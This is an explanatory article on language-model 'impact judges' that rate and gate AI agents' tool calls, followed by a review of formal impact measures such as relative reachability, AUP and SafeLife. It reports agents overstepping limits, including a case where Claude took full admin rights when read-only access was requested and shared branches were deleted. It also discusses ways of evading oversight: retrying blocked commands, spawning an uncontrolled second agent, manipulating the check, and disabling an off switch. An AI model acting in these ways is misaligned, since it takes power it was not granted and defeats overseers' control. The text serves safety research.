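# Language models as judges of the impact and reversibility of AI agents' actions

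## What an impact judge does

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. The model writes a *tool call*, which gives a tool's name and arguments, and ordinary software carries out the action, such as running code, editing a file or sending a message. An *impact judge* is a language model that rates a tool call before it runs on how much it would change, how hard the change would be to undo, and how much it would add to what the agent could do later. Depending on the rating, a *gate* lets the action run, refers it to a person, or blocks it.

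Two groups came to use impact judges for different reasons. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, wanted agents that finish a task with few side effects, and tried to express "few side effects" as a formula. Companies that make coding agents wanted to stop interrupting users at every command, and some now include these judges in their products.

### One tool call, from proposal to verdict

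Suppose an engineer tells a coding agent that a test server's disk is nearly full and asks it to free some space. The agent checks what is using the disk, empties a download cache, then finds a database table, `orders_2022`, which takes up 40 gigabytes and has had no new entries for over a year. It proposes a call to its database tool with the argument `DROP TABLE orders_2022`, which would delete the table and everything in it.

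The software around the agent pauses the tool call and sends the judge text containing the engineer's request, the session history so far, the exact call, and some facts about the environment. Those facts are that this is a test server, that no backup of the table is on record, and that a monthly sales report still reads from the table.

Systems differ in how much information they give the judge. *POLAR* (2026), a method for preventing risky tool calls, includes for comparison a minimal judge that gets only the tool's name and arguments and must answer with one word, REVERSIBLE or IRREVERSIBLE. Neither a human nor a model could tell from that information whether a copy of `orders_2022` exists. The design in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the judge the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's own prose and the tool results. It removes the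 prose because an agent could write a persuasive excuse ("nothing reads this table any more"), and the tool results because a web page or file can carry planted instructions. Without the tool results, if the user never named the table, the judge cannot tell whether the agent found the name in a listing or made it up. Anthropic has since restored some facts. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the judge now gets the current state of a code repository before any command that could discard unsaved work there.

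Along with the bundle comes a rubric. An invented but typical one has three scales:

| | 0 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | A scratch file changes | A team loses a day's work | The whole company or its customers feel it |
| Difficulty of undoing | One command restores everything | Someone can rebuild it with real effort | Nobody can restore it |
| Power gain | No new access or resources | Access to one more system | Full control of every system |

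For the table deletion, the judge returns 6 for impact (the sales report will break), 9 for difficulty of undoing, and 0 for power gain. The gate compares these scores with thresholds that the engineer's company chose in advance. For example, it might block a call when impact and difficulty both reach 8, or when power gain reaches 8. It might refer a call to a person when impact alone reaches 8, when impact and difficulty both reach 5, or when power gain reaches 5, and let all other calls run. Under these rules, the deletion goes to the engineer because impact and difficulty are both above 5. The engineer sees the command and the judge's reason on the screen.

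The same command gets different scores when the facts change. If someone tested a backup of the table yesterday, the difficulty score falls to 2 and the deletion runs without confirmation. If the server is live and the table is the only record of customers' invoices, both scores become 9 and the gate blocks the call. The agent is told that the call was refused and why, and can try something milder, such as compressing old log files.

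An impact judge doesn't have to give a numeric score. In *Magentic-UI*, a research prototype from Microsoft (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), the judge answers only yes or no to whether a person must approve an action. The prompt lists four considerations, including whether the action could cause irreversible changes or "require complex steps to undo", and a yes to any one of them is enough to require approval. A developer marks each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always goes to the user, scrolling a page never does, and only the "maybe" group reaches the model. This group includes clicking a button, since the effect depends on the button. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) uses four verdicts: allow, warn, block and review. A warned action still runs, while "review" passes the decision to a person or a second policy. If the judge is unreachable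 or its reply is garbled, the verdict defaults to review.

### Impact, reversibility and power gain

*Impact* is the size of the difference an action makes compared with a baseline, usually the agent doing nothing. It is not the same as harm, because a large change may be what somebody wanted.

*Reversibility* is whether someone can restore the earlier state, who can do it, and how difficult or expensive that would be. The last two cause most of the difficulty. The first question in Yang's rubric for labelling test cases is whether the effect can be undone without outside help such as backups or support tickets. If it can't, the action is rated at least "high", which means it should be blocked. Under that rule, the engineer's backup would not count, and the deletion allowed in the earlier example would be blocked. Both readings are reasonable, and they differ on whether to treat a backup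 as part of the system or as luck.

*Compensation* is a later action, such as a refund, that makes up for an effect without fully restoring what was there. The one-word judge described above counts an effect as reversible if someone can compensate for it. *POLAR* itself gives a call full credit when another call exactly inverts it, and reduced credit, minus an estimated loss, when another call only compensates for it. An undo that works only within some limit keeps its credit while the limit holds. A call that permanently uses something up or takes effect outside the system gets zero credit.

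*Power gain* is an increase in what the agent could later achieve, through resources, access or influence. For example, Anthropic reports that when someone in its offices asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

The three properties come apart, as a few more calls through the same invented gate make plain:

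| Proposed action | Impact | Difficulty of undoing | Power gain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email a colleague to say the disk is full | 1 | 10 | 0 | Allow |
| Halve every price in an online shop | 8 | 2 | 0 | Ask |
| Create a second administrator account | 0 | 1 | 7 | Ask |
| Delete `orders_2022`, no backup on record | 6 | 9 | 0 | Ask |

Nobody can unsend the email, but it has little impact. One command restores the old prices, but every customer sees the new ones in the meantime, and the shop can only compensate for orders that came in at half price. Actions like this tend to become harder to reverse over time, so a reversibility score of 2 that is right for the first minute is wrong by the evening. The new account breaks nothing and takes a second to delete, but it changes what the agent could do later.

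A single score blurs the difference between the size of a harm and its permanence. To re-grade past sessions, Anthropic used a 0–10 harm scale on which overwriting a scratch file is 0, deleting rows from a live database is 7 and irreversible company-wide damage is 10. This scale works well enough for ranking serious incidents, but it has no obvious place for an administrator account that has not been used yet.

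### Why the rule needs an interpreter

The rule "avoid irreversible actions" is harder to program than it looks, because taken literally it forbids everything. Even emptying the download cache is irreversible, since those exact files with those exact dates will never return. *Low impact*, an article on the alignment theory site Arbital, argues that no action has zero impact, since even the twitch of a thumb has a tiny gravitational effect on distant atoms. Somebody therefore has to decide which changes count, and a list of them is long and fragile because "bad" and "important" depend on what people value.

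An impact judge has to interpret the user's request as well as the rule. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, warns of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". Anthropic logged a similar real case, in which a user asked its agent to "clean up old branches", meaning side versions of some code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The wording of the request permitted this, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic's guidance for Claude says requests should be read "neither too literally nor too liberally". It is hard to see how a list of forbidden commands could do that, whereas a language model can at least consider the request, the command and the circumstances together.

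Developers also put the rule in the agent's own instructions. OpenAI tells its models to take extra care with tool calls that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. But an agent that has misread the request will apply the rule to its misreading. If it has concluded that `orders_2022` is rubbish, it won't treat deleting it as a case for extra care. Yang argues that an outside check can catch mistakes that a safety-trained model still makes, and that it doesn't require retraining the agent.

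Engineers know best what they want an agent to do, but they may still approve a dangerous command when asked. For a long time, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these requests by Anthropic's first count, and 97% by its count of August 2026. Those rates alone prove little, because most commands are harmless and approval is usually right. So Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

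Anthropic had a stake in this result, since it published the figures to explain why a judge was becoming the default. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, and someone guarding their own database might check more carefully, so I would not rely on the 13.6% figure.

Differences in stakes don't explain the decline over a session as easily, since the stakes were the same at the start as at the end. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of single permission requests. People seem to read requests that are rare and worth reading, and a gate is a way to limit requests to those.

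### Gate and penalty

The same score can do another job. During training, a developer can subtract it from the agent's reward, so that the agent learns to prefer low-scoring actions:

reward = usefulness − λ × impact

The *penalty weight* λ sets how heavily impact counts against usefulness. In the full-disk example, deleting the table might have usefulness 10 and impact 6, emptying the caches usefulness 4 and impact 1, and doing nothing 0 on both. With λ at 0.5, deletion scores 7 and emptying the caches scores 3.5, so the agent deletes the table. With λ at 2, deletion scores −2 and emptying the caches scores 2, so the agent empties the caches. With λ at 5, both actions score below zero, so the agent does nothing, which is safe but leaves the disk full.

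A gate compares an action's impact score with a threshold, without weighing the score against the action's benefit. An action that scores 6 gets the same result however badly the engineer needs the space. Arbital covers both uses of impact, as a penalty inside the agent's objective and, as a fallback, as a way to pick out the parts of a plan that the operators should hear about. According to the article, the penalty rewards the agent for finding loopholes in the definition of impact. A gate creates less of this incentive, but some remains because a blocked agent can try again with a different command. Anthropic limits retries by sending the decision to a person after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

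Anthropic used models to give feedback in training before it used them to judge agents' actions in deployment. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* explains, a model evaluates outputs against written principles, and that feedback shapes the model being trained. The method does not check the model's tool calls once training ends. From here on, "impact judge" means a model that checks an agent's tool calls before they run, unless the text mentions training.

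### Counting a judge's mistakes

A judge can err by letting a dangerous action through or by stopping a harmless one. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* attributes the first error to unclear requests or missing facts about the environment. Suppose people who know the server label 200 proposed tool calls, and the judge then rates them. "Flags" here means either asking or blocking.

| | Judge flags | Judge allows | Total |
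|---|---|---|---|
| People say high-impact | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| People say harmless | 18 | 162 | 180 |
| Total | 34 | 166 | 200 |

The *miss rate* is the share of high-impact actions that the judge lets through, here 4 out of 20, or 20%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless actions that it flags, here 18 out of 180, or 10%. Engineers usually call these the false-negative and false-positive rates. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate but raises the false-alarm rate.

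A false-positive rate of ten per cent is too high when dangerous calls are rare. If one call in a thousand is high-impact, then 10,000 calls contain ten of them. At the rates in the table, the judge would catch eight of the ten and also flag about a thousand harmless calls, which the engineer would again have to approve by hand.

Plain agreement is a poor summary for the same reason. Judge and people agree on 178 of the 200 calls, or 89%. A judge that allowed everything would agree with them on 180, and would be worthless. *Cohen's kappa*, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this by removing the agreement that chance alone would produce:

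κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if people and the judge each assigned labels at random, at the rates they actually used. People label 10% of the calls high-impact and the judge flags 17%, so p_e = 0.10 × 0.17 + 0.90 × 0.83 = 0.764. Then κ = (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764) ≈ 0.53. Perfect agreement would give a κ of 1, and the judge that allows everything gets exactly 0.

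Kappa measures agreement between two raters without assuming that either is right, whereas the miss rate assumes that the human labels are correct. The difference matters because people also disagree with each other. Yang, who labelled his own test cases, expects outside annotators to reach a kappa above 0.7 on the verdict but only above 0.55 on the level of risk, though these figures are not measurements. When two careful engineers would label an action differently, a judge's disagreement with the label is weak evidence that the judge is wrong.

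Whether impact judges are worth building depends on whether their ratings match those of informed people, and whether those ratings stay accurate when an agent shifts, through training or retrying, towards actions the judges let through. It also depends on how a model's interpretation of "impact" compares with the formulas that alignment researchers wrote for the same idea.

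## Formal impact measures and why they are hard to apply

In reinforcement learning, a designer gives outcomes a numerical *reward*, and the agent learns by trial and error to maximize it. Someone who wants a robot to carry a box across a room will probably reward it only for getting the box there. If a vase stands on the shortest path, the robot will knock it over, because that path is quicker and breaking the vase doesn't reduce the reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses this example to introduce the problem of *side effects*. The designer could subtract reward for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short-circuit a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every kind of damage in advance.

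One suggestion in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is to penalise change to the environment in general. The paper argues that side effects are likely to be bad on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings roughly as they like them. It also suggests that one penalty might serve many tasks, since knocking over furniture is a mistake for both a painting robot and a cleaning robot.

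*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of research on low-impact AI, starts from a puzzle set by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. An AI must put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. The AI has to be powerful, because copying a strawberry that exactly is far beyond present technology. The Arbital article on low impact discusses how to make "do nothing else" precise.

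Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the aim as U = u − μR, the same penalty formula as before, with u for usefulness, R for impact and μ for the penalty weight. They put an upper limit on u, so that the AI can't justify an enormous impact with an enormous gain on the task. Defining R is harder, since no action has zero impact. Their main proposal was to describe the world by millions or billions of unrelated measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and to treat two worlds as the same if every measurement matches. Impact is then the largest difference that switching the AI on makes to the probability of any such description:

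R = max over descriptions V of |P(V given AI on) − P(V given AI off)|

Armstrong and Levinstein used probabilities so that unpredictable consequences wouldn't count. Suppose an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, and this tips a very close election. The effect is huge, but nobody could have foreseen it, so the AI's choice should count as low-impact. An AI that set out to take over the world, however, would predictably disturb some of the measurements the penalty is based on. Armstrong and Levinstein conceded that an AI already in control could set those measurements to any values, so the penalty has to stop it before then. Four years later, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) knew of no working method that compared probabilities in this way. The measures that researchers did build are narrower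 and concern what the agent could still do afterwards.

### Relative reachability

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) measures impact by the options an action closes off. It defines the *reachability* of state y from state x, R(x; y), as the highest expected value of γ^N that the agent can achieve, where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y. With γ at 0.9, a state two steps away has reachability 0.81. With γ at 1, distance doesn't matter, and reachability is the best chance of ever reaching y.

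*Relative reachability* is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with a baseline state b:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, |S| is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over every state x. The max discards any gains, so a state that has become easier to reach doesn't cancel out one that the agent can no longer reach. Because d is a penalty, not a ban, an agent can still break eggs to make an omelette if the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

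A simpler measure penalizes the agent only if it can no longer return to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues showed a flaw in this measure using a *gridworld*, a small grid on which an agent moves one square at a time. A box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it stays for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. The agent can push the box back from the right, but then ends up on the other side of it, so neither choice lets the agent restore the exact starting arrangement. The measure therefore gives both moves the maximum penalty of 1, just as it would penalize breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred.

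Relative reachability penalizes the push into the corner more than the push to the right. Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten possible states, all reachable if the agent does nothing, and that γ is 1. The penalty is 0.1 if nine states remain reachable after the push to the right, and 0.6 if only four remain reachable after the push into the corner. In the actual experiment, agents using the simple measure pushed the box into the corner, as did agents with no penalty, while agents using relative reachability nearly always took the longer route.

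### What to compare an action with

The choice of baseline matters at least as much as the formula. The most obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent with this *starting-state baseline* would resist every change, including natural changes and those people make. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent's goal is elsewhere, and it can get there just as fast without touching the sushi. On a scale from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for ideal behaviour, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With relative reachability and a starting-state baseline, the score fell to 0 because the agent took the dish off the belt to stop the customer eating it, a behaviour called *interference*. On a live database, the same penalty would give an agent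 a reason to block new orders.

The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. A problem can arise when the belt instead carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent is rewarded for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent can therefore reduce its penalty by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, which researchers call *offsetting*. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 here, and one with relative reachability and an inaction baseline scored 0 when γ was below 1. With γ at 1, the agent had no penalty to offset, because lifting the vase is reversible.

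*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized once for lifting the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting it back. Krakovna and colleagues adopted a version of this baseline. It passed the sushi and vase tests, but it needs a correction for delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. The correction is to simulate the future after the action and after doing nothing, with the agent idle from then on in both cases, and compare the two.

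In the sushi and vase worlds, adding a penalty made a previously well-behaved agent behave badly. Krakovna and colleagues designed those worlds to expose bad incentives, so the scores don't show how often a penalty would cause bad behavior in practice. Their good results also relied partly on a measure of the designer's true preferences, which nobody has for a real task. They used it to choose the best-scoring weight for each penalty.

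### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replaced the question "which states can the agent still reach?" with "how well could the agent still pursue other goals?" Their method, *attainable utility preservation* or AUP, uses a set of auxiliary rewards. For each one, Q_i(s, a) is the most reward of type i that the agent could collect, counting later reward for less, if it took action a in state s and then pursued that reward as well as possible. The penalty adds up how far the action moves these values from where doing nothing (the *no-op*) would leave them:

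penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op)|

scale(s) = Σ Q_i(s, no-op)

AUP reward = task reward − λ × penalty / scale

Dividing by the scale is necessary because the units of a reward are arbitrary. If a designer doubles every auxiliary reward, the penalty and the scale both double, so their ratio stays the same.

Take the coding agent that wants to delete the table `orders_2022`, and suppose it has three auxiliary goals with these invented values:

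| Auxiliary goal | Value if it does nothing | Value if it deletes the table | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce old sales reports | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Keep the server answering | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Store new data | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Total | 23 | | 10 |

The penalty is 10 and the scale is 23, so the ratio is about 0.43. Suppose deleting the table earns a task reward of 3 and doing nothing earns 0. Deletion is then worth 3 − λ × 10/23, so the agent deletes the table if λ is below 6.9 and leaves it alone if λ is higher. For example, deletion is worth about 0.83 when λ is 5 and about −0.04 when λ is 7.

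Four of the ten penalty points come from the extra room for new data, which the engineer asked for. Turner and colleagues chose to penalise gains in ability as well as losses because of the off switch. An agent that someone has switched off can't achieve anything, so disabling the switch raises nearly every auxiliary value and lowers none. If only losses were penalised, the agent could disable the switch without penalty. Counting gains also makes AUP in part a penalty on gaining power, a concept with its own formal definitions.

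Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds. In *Options*, the agent should avoid pushing a crate into a corner, and in *Damage*, it should avoid bumping into a person. In *Correction*, it should leave its off switch alone even though it will be shut down before it reaches the goal. *Offset* is the example with the vase on the belt. In *Interference*, the agent should let a pallet reach the person waiting for it. In the table, "Yes" means the best possible outcome.

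| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, counting losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, full version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

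These results don't really show that AUP is better than relative reachability. Each failure of relative reachability is associated with a design choice that also made a version of AUP fail, and Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with a stepwise baseline and a penalty on gains.

More surprisingly, five randomly generated auxiliary rewards were enough to stop the agent wedging the crate in *Options*, although none of them described crates or people. Turner and colleagues' explanation is that the ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to achieve others. A wedged crate gets in the way of many goals, so its effect shows up even when the goals are random.

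The full version of AUP had a perfect model of its tiny world and looked nine steps ahead. A version that had no such model and learned its values by trial and error failed *Correction*, because it compared only a single step and the benefit of disabling the switch came later. That version also never finished a task when λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which brings every auxiliary value to zero. The penalty then equals the scale, so the reward for success is 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

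### SafeLife

Gridworlds with a few dozen states can show that an incentive exists, but not whether a method works when side effects are everywhere. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, built a harder test from Conway's Game of Life. Each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many living neighbours it has, so disturbing one cell can set off changes far away. The agent moves through the grid and earns reward for creating patterns in marked squares or removing red cells. There are also fragile green patterns nearby, which don't affect its reward, and some levels contain "spawners" that keep producing yellow cells at random.

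Wainwright and Eckersley trained some agents with no penalty and others with a simple starting-state penalty of λ for each cell that differed from its original condition. They ran each agent ten times on each of 100 test levels per task. In the results below, every measure runs from 0 to about 1, and lower damage scores are better.

| Task | λ | Task performance | Damage to green | Damage to yellow |
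|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, no spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | none present |
| | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.21 | none present |
| | 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.13 | none present |
| Remove patterns, no spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | none present |
| | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.19 | none present |
| Remove patterns, spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

In the still worlds, the penalty made the agent somewhat safer but reduced its performance. Around spawners, it worked badly. The agent with no penalty left the yellow patterns more or less alone, since its yellow score of about 0.1 is just measurement noise. With λ at 0.5, the agent destroyed nearly all of them, because every new yellow cell was a departure from the starting state and killing it undid the change. The average number of steps it needed to finish the task also rose from 131 to 988. With λ at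 1.5, it did little damage but also got very little of the task done. On a separate task, where the agent only had to find the exit, a λ of 0.1 cut the success rate from 64% to 6.7% and did not reduce the damage to green patterns.

This is the sushi problem at a larger scale. Wainwright and Eckersley did not expect such a crude penalty to work in a changing environment, and they did not test relative reachability or AUP. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. SafeLife has billions of states, too many to give each a random reward, so they let an agent explore for 100,000 steps and trained a small neural network to compress each of the agent's observations into a single number. They used this number as the only auxiliary reward, though they had not chosen it to represent anything in particular.

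On the task of creating patterns near spawners, the AUP agent earned 11% more reward than an agent with no penalty and caused 61% fewer side effects. The extra reward was unexpected, and Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn faster. AUP did less well on other tasks. It cut side effects by only a quarter when the agent had to remove patterns in an easy still world, and by 37% in a crowded still world, where it earned less reward. When λ was too high, the agent stopped moving.

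AUP clearly did better than the starting-state penalty in a changing world, where that penalty usually left the agent with no reward. It is less clear how far this result generalizes, because the evaluation used the same levels as training, counted damage only to green cells, and left out the task on which the agent under the simpler penalty had wiped out the yellow cells. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards also gave worse results than using one, the opposite of what happened in the gridworlds. Nobody had a good explanation for this, so it is hard to predict where the method will work.

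### Objections to the formulas

A size-of-change measure doesn't distinguish good effects from bad. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste it releases. One reaction produces a little waste, mostly toxic, and another produces more waste, all harmless. The AI will choose the toxic reaction. Changing the penalty's weight, λ, doesn't help, since the AI will still release the toxic waste if λ is low and will shut down the plant if λ is high. If the AI found a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost, the penalty would discourage that as well.

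AUP partly avoids this problem because a designer can choose auxiliary rewards that reflect what people care about. With an auxiliary reward for clean water, AUP would heavily penalize the toxic reaction. But someone then has to specify what people care about, which impact measures were supposed to make unnecessary. Stuart Armstrong made a similar point on the web forum LessWrong in 2021, and Naiff and Goel retell his argument. Suppose an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact is measured by displaced mass, killing everyone would count as trivial compared with that shift.

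Naiff and Goel accept that impact depends on human values, but think it is easier to specify than the values themselves. People who disagree strongly about whether an invasion is right will still agree that it is a big event. A designer can also be cautious and treat an action as high-impact if anyone would. Naiff and Goel seem right about invasions, but we would need ratings from people to know whether they agree as readily about deleting a branch or changing a permission.

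"Doing nothing" is also a poor standard of safety in many jobs. A driver who lets go of the wheel on a bend will crash, so a stepwise baseline includes a crash at every moment on the bend. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent would then get no extra penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash in the baseline spills it too. Amodei and colleagues suggested comparing with a cautious policy already known to be safe, but someone has to design that policy for each kind of work.

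The stepwise baseline also rules out offsetting that people want. In an example that Lindner and colleagues take from later work by Krakovna's group, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. With a stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door and gets no credit for closing it. Krakovna's group proposed allowing all offsetting and rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays done. Lindner and colleagues reply that some tasks have no finished state, that a reward large enough to prevent bad offsetting may also outweigh real damage, and that an agent that earns reward for as long as it runs has a reason to avoid being switched off. They suggest identifying which effects follow from the finished task and protecting only those from offsetting. This is feasible for a task with a clear goal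 and a known causal diagram, but they leave the general case open.

All these formulas also need a model of the world. Relative reachability in its exact form compares every pair of states and uses a simulator to find out what would have happened otherwise, which Krakovna and colleagues say is not practical beyond gridworlds. AUP needs less because an agent can learn the auxiliary values from experience, but in SafeLife this took a million practice steps per auxiliary reward. Companies can't let an agent practise like this on real systems, for example by repeatedly deleting a database to learn its value. A better model can also make the penalty less useful. In a chaotic world, an agent that predicts consequences in fine detail will find that everything it does changes a great deal, so the penalty will push it towards doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues think that comparing probabilities,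 as Armstrong and Levinstein proposed, might fix this.

Nobody has a principled way to set λ. Turner and colleagues describe it roughly as the designer's degree of doubt about the task reward, and they suggest starting high and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues object that the safe range may be so narrow that the designer skips it. In the first full-disk example, with its simple impact scores, the agent emptied the caches at λ = 2, but a designer who tried 5 and then 0.5 would see only an idle agent and then one that deletes the table. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a way to adjust λ while the agent runs, with statistical guarantees on the long-run rate of bad outcomes, and allows arbitrary scoring functions in place of Q-values. The designer then doesn't have to guess λ, but somebody must be able to recognise a bad outcome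 when it happens.

### Whether impact measures help at all

The most damaging objection is that a capable agent could incur little penalty and still have enormous effects. AUP and relative reachability measure the agent's own abilities. Armstrong argued on LessWrong in 2020 that an agent could therefore build a second agent outside its own control and let that one act without limits. The first agent's abilities would hardly change, so it would incur almost no penalty. A coding agent might do this by starting another agent under a separate account. According to Naiff and Goel's summary, this trick avoids a penalty on gaining ability but not one on losing it. They add that penalizing losses offers little protection, because an agent with enough power can do drastic things without losing any options. It might also persuade a person to act on its behalf.

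Armstrong and Levinstein's list of measurements is less exposed to this because it describes the world rather than the agent, so a second agent's effects would show up in it. But it is the measure that nobody has managed to build. It is also open to another of Naiff and Goel's worries, that an agent computes its impact from its own model of the world and so has a reason to prefer a model that predicts small effects. They found very little research on that problem.

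Defenders of impact measures have mostly made modest claims. Krakovna and colleagues called avoiding interference and offsetting "a bare minimum" for a safe and useful agent, and did not present relative reachability as a complete solution. The experiments support these modest claims, since they show that in worlds small enough to check, researchers can find specific bad incentives and remove them by changing the baseline or the measure. But there is no experimental evidence that any existing formula would restrain an agent capable of looking for loopholes, and Armstrong's argument is a good reason to doubt that one would.

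Both Lindner and colleagues and Naiff and Goel propose involving people. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a signal to ask the designer instead of subtracting it from the reward. This is close to how a gate works, and would be especially useful when the task and the penalty conflict, as in the chemical plant. Krakovna and colleagues had been sceptical of learning impact from human oversight. They couldn't tell how well an agent would generalise from the situations people had shown it, and they expected a built-in penalty to be more reliable. By 2023 Naiff and Goel saw more promise in human feedback. They suggested that a model that already has broad knowledge of the world could learn a rough notion of impact from people's ratings, perhaps as a separate classifier that checks the agent, but warned that the agent might learn to manipulate the check.

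## Replacing the formula with a model's judgement

Naiff and Goel suggested learning impact from people's ratings, but that still requires collecting the ratings and training a classifier on them. An impact judge skips both steps by relying on what a language model has already learned about databases, contracts and offices. This avoids several problems with the formulas but loses some of their strengths.

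| | Formula | Impact judge |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The designer states it exactly, but it may be unsafe | The model picks one from context, usually without stating it |
| Delayed effects | Require a simulation of the future | The model guesses from general knowledge |
| Good and bad effects | Both count, unless the designer's auxiliary goals separate them | The model can separate them, using values it learned in training |
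| Knowledge of the environment | Requires a full model or long practice | Broad general knowledge, but only those local facts that are in the prompt |
| Cost per action | Low, after expensive learning | At least one model call, with no learning beforehand |
| Consistency | The same inputs give the same number | Chance and wording can change the score |
| Guarantees | Researchers can work out the incentives exactly in small worlds | None from the judge alone |

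The judge's biggest advantage is in choosing a baseline. Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing can be unsafe even for an agent that has not acted yet, such as one taking over a moving car from a human driver. A coding agent is in the same position if an engineer hands it a half-finished database upgrade with customers locked out. A judge can compare the agent's next command with what a careful engineer would do, without anyone having to code that behavior. But the judge's output may not show which baseline it used. If it compares one deletion with leaving the disk alone, and the next with the crash that a full disk would cause, the two scores don't measure the same thing. The designer can prevent this by specifying a baseline in the rubric, but then has to choose it rather than leave the choice to the judge.

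The formulas count delayed effects by simulating a future in which the agent does nothing after the action. Lindner and colleagues object that this makes a jump look worse than it is, because the simulated agent can't prepare for its landing. For the same reason, locking a database table would look permanent even if the agent planned to unlock it a minute later. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating what the agent would do next instead. A judge that has the agent's plan can account for the unlocking, but its score is then right only if the agent follows the plan.

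In the chemical plant example, the formula scored a little toxic waste as better than a lot of harmless waste. A language model should judge this better, because its training text covers which substances are toxic. It can also give no weight to changes that nobody cares about. Lindner and colleagues discuss describing the world in coarser terms to keep a formula from discouraging all action in a chaotic world, though only as a partial remedy. A language model judge already works in coarse terms, since its prompt describes a broken sales report and not the position of every byte.

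The drawback is that the score now depends on values, which people don't always share. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, asked 230 people to compare plans for cleaning up after an agent had caused harm. On 150 pairs that two people rated independently, Cohen's kappa was only 0.15. People generally preferred fast, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones. This figure isn't an estimate of agreement about impact, because choosing between two decent plans is harder than noticing that a deletion is serious. But the disagreement matters for the "difficulty of undoing" scale, because a judge can't rate how hard it is to put something right without some idea of what "right" would be.

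The formulas are more efficient and consistent than a judge. Once an agent has learned its auxiliary values, looking them up takes almost no computation, whereas a judge needs a model call for every action. A judge may also score the same action 7 on one run and 8 on the next, which matters if the gate blocks at 8. Researchers can calculate what a penalty will make an agent do in a gridworld, but nobody can do this for a judge, so any guarantee has to come from the system built around it.

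### How small steps add up

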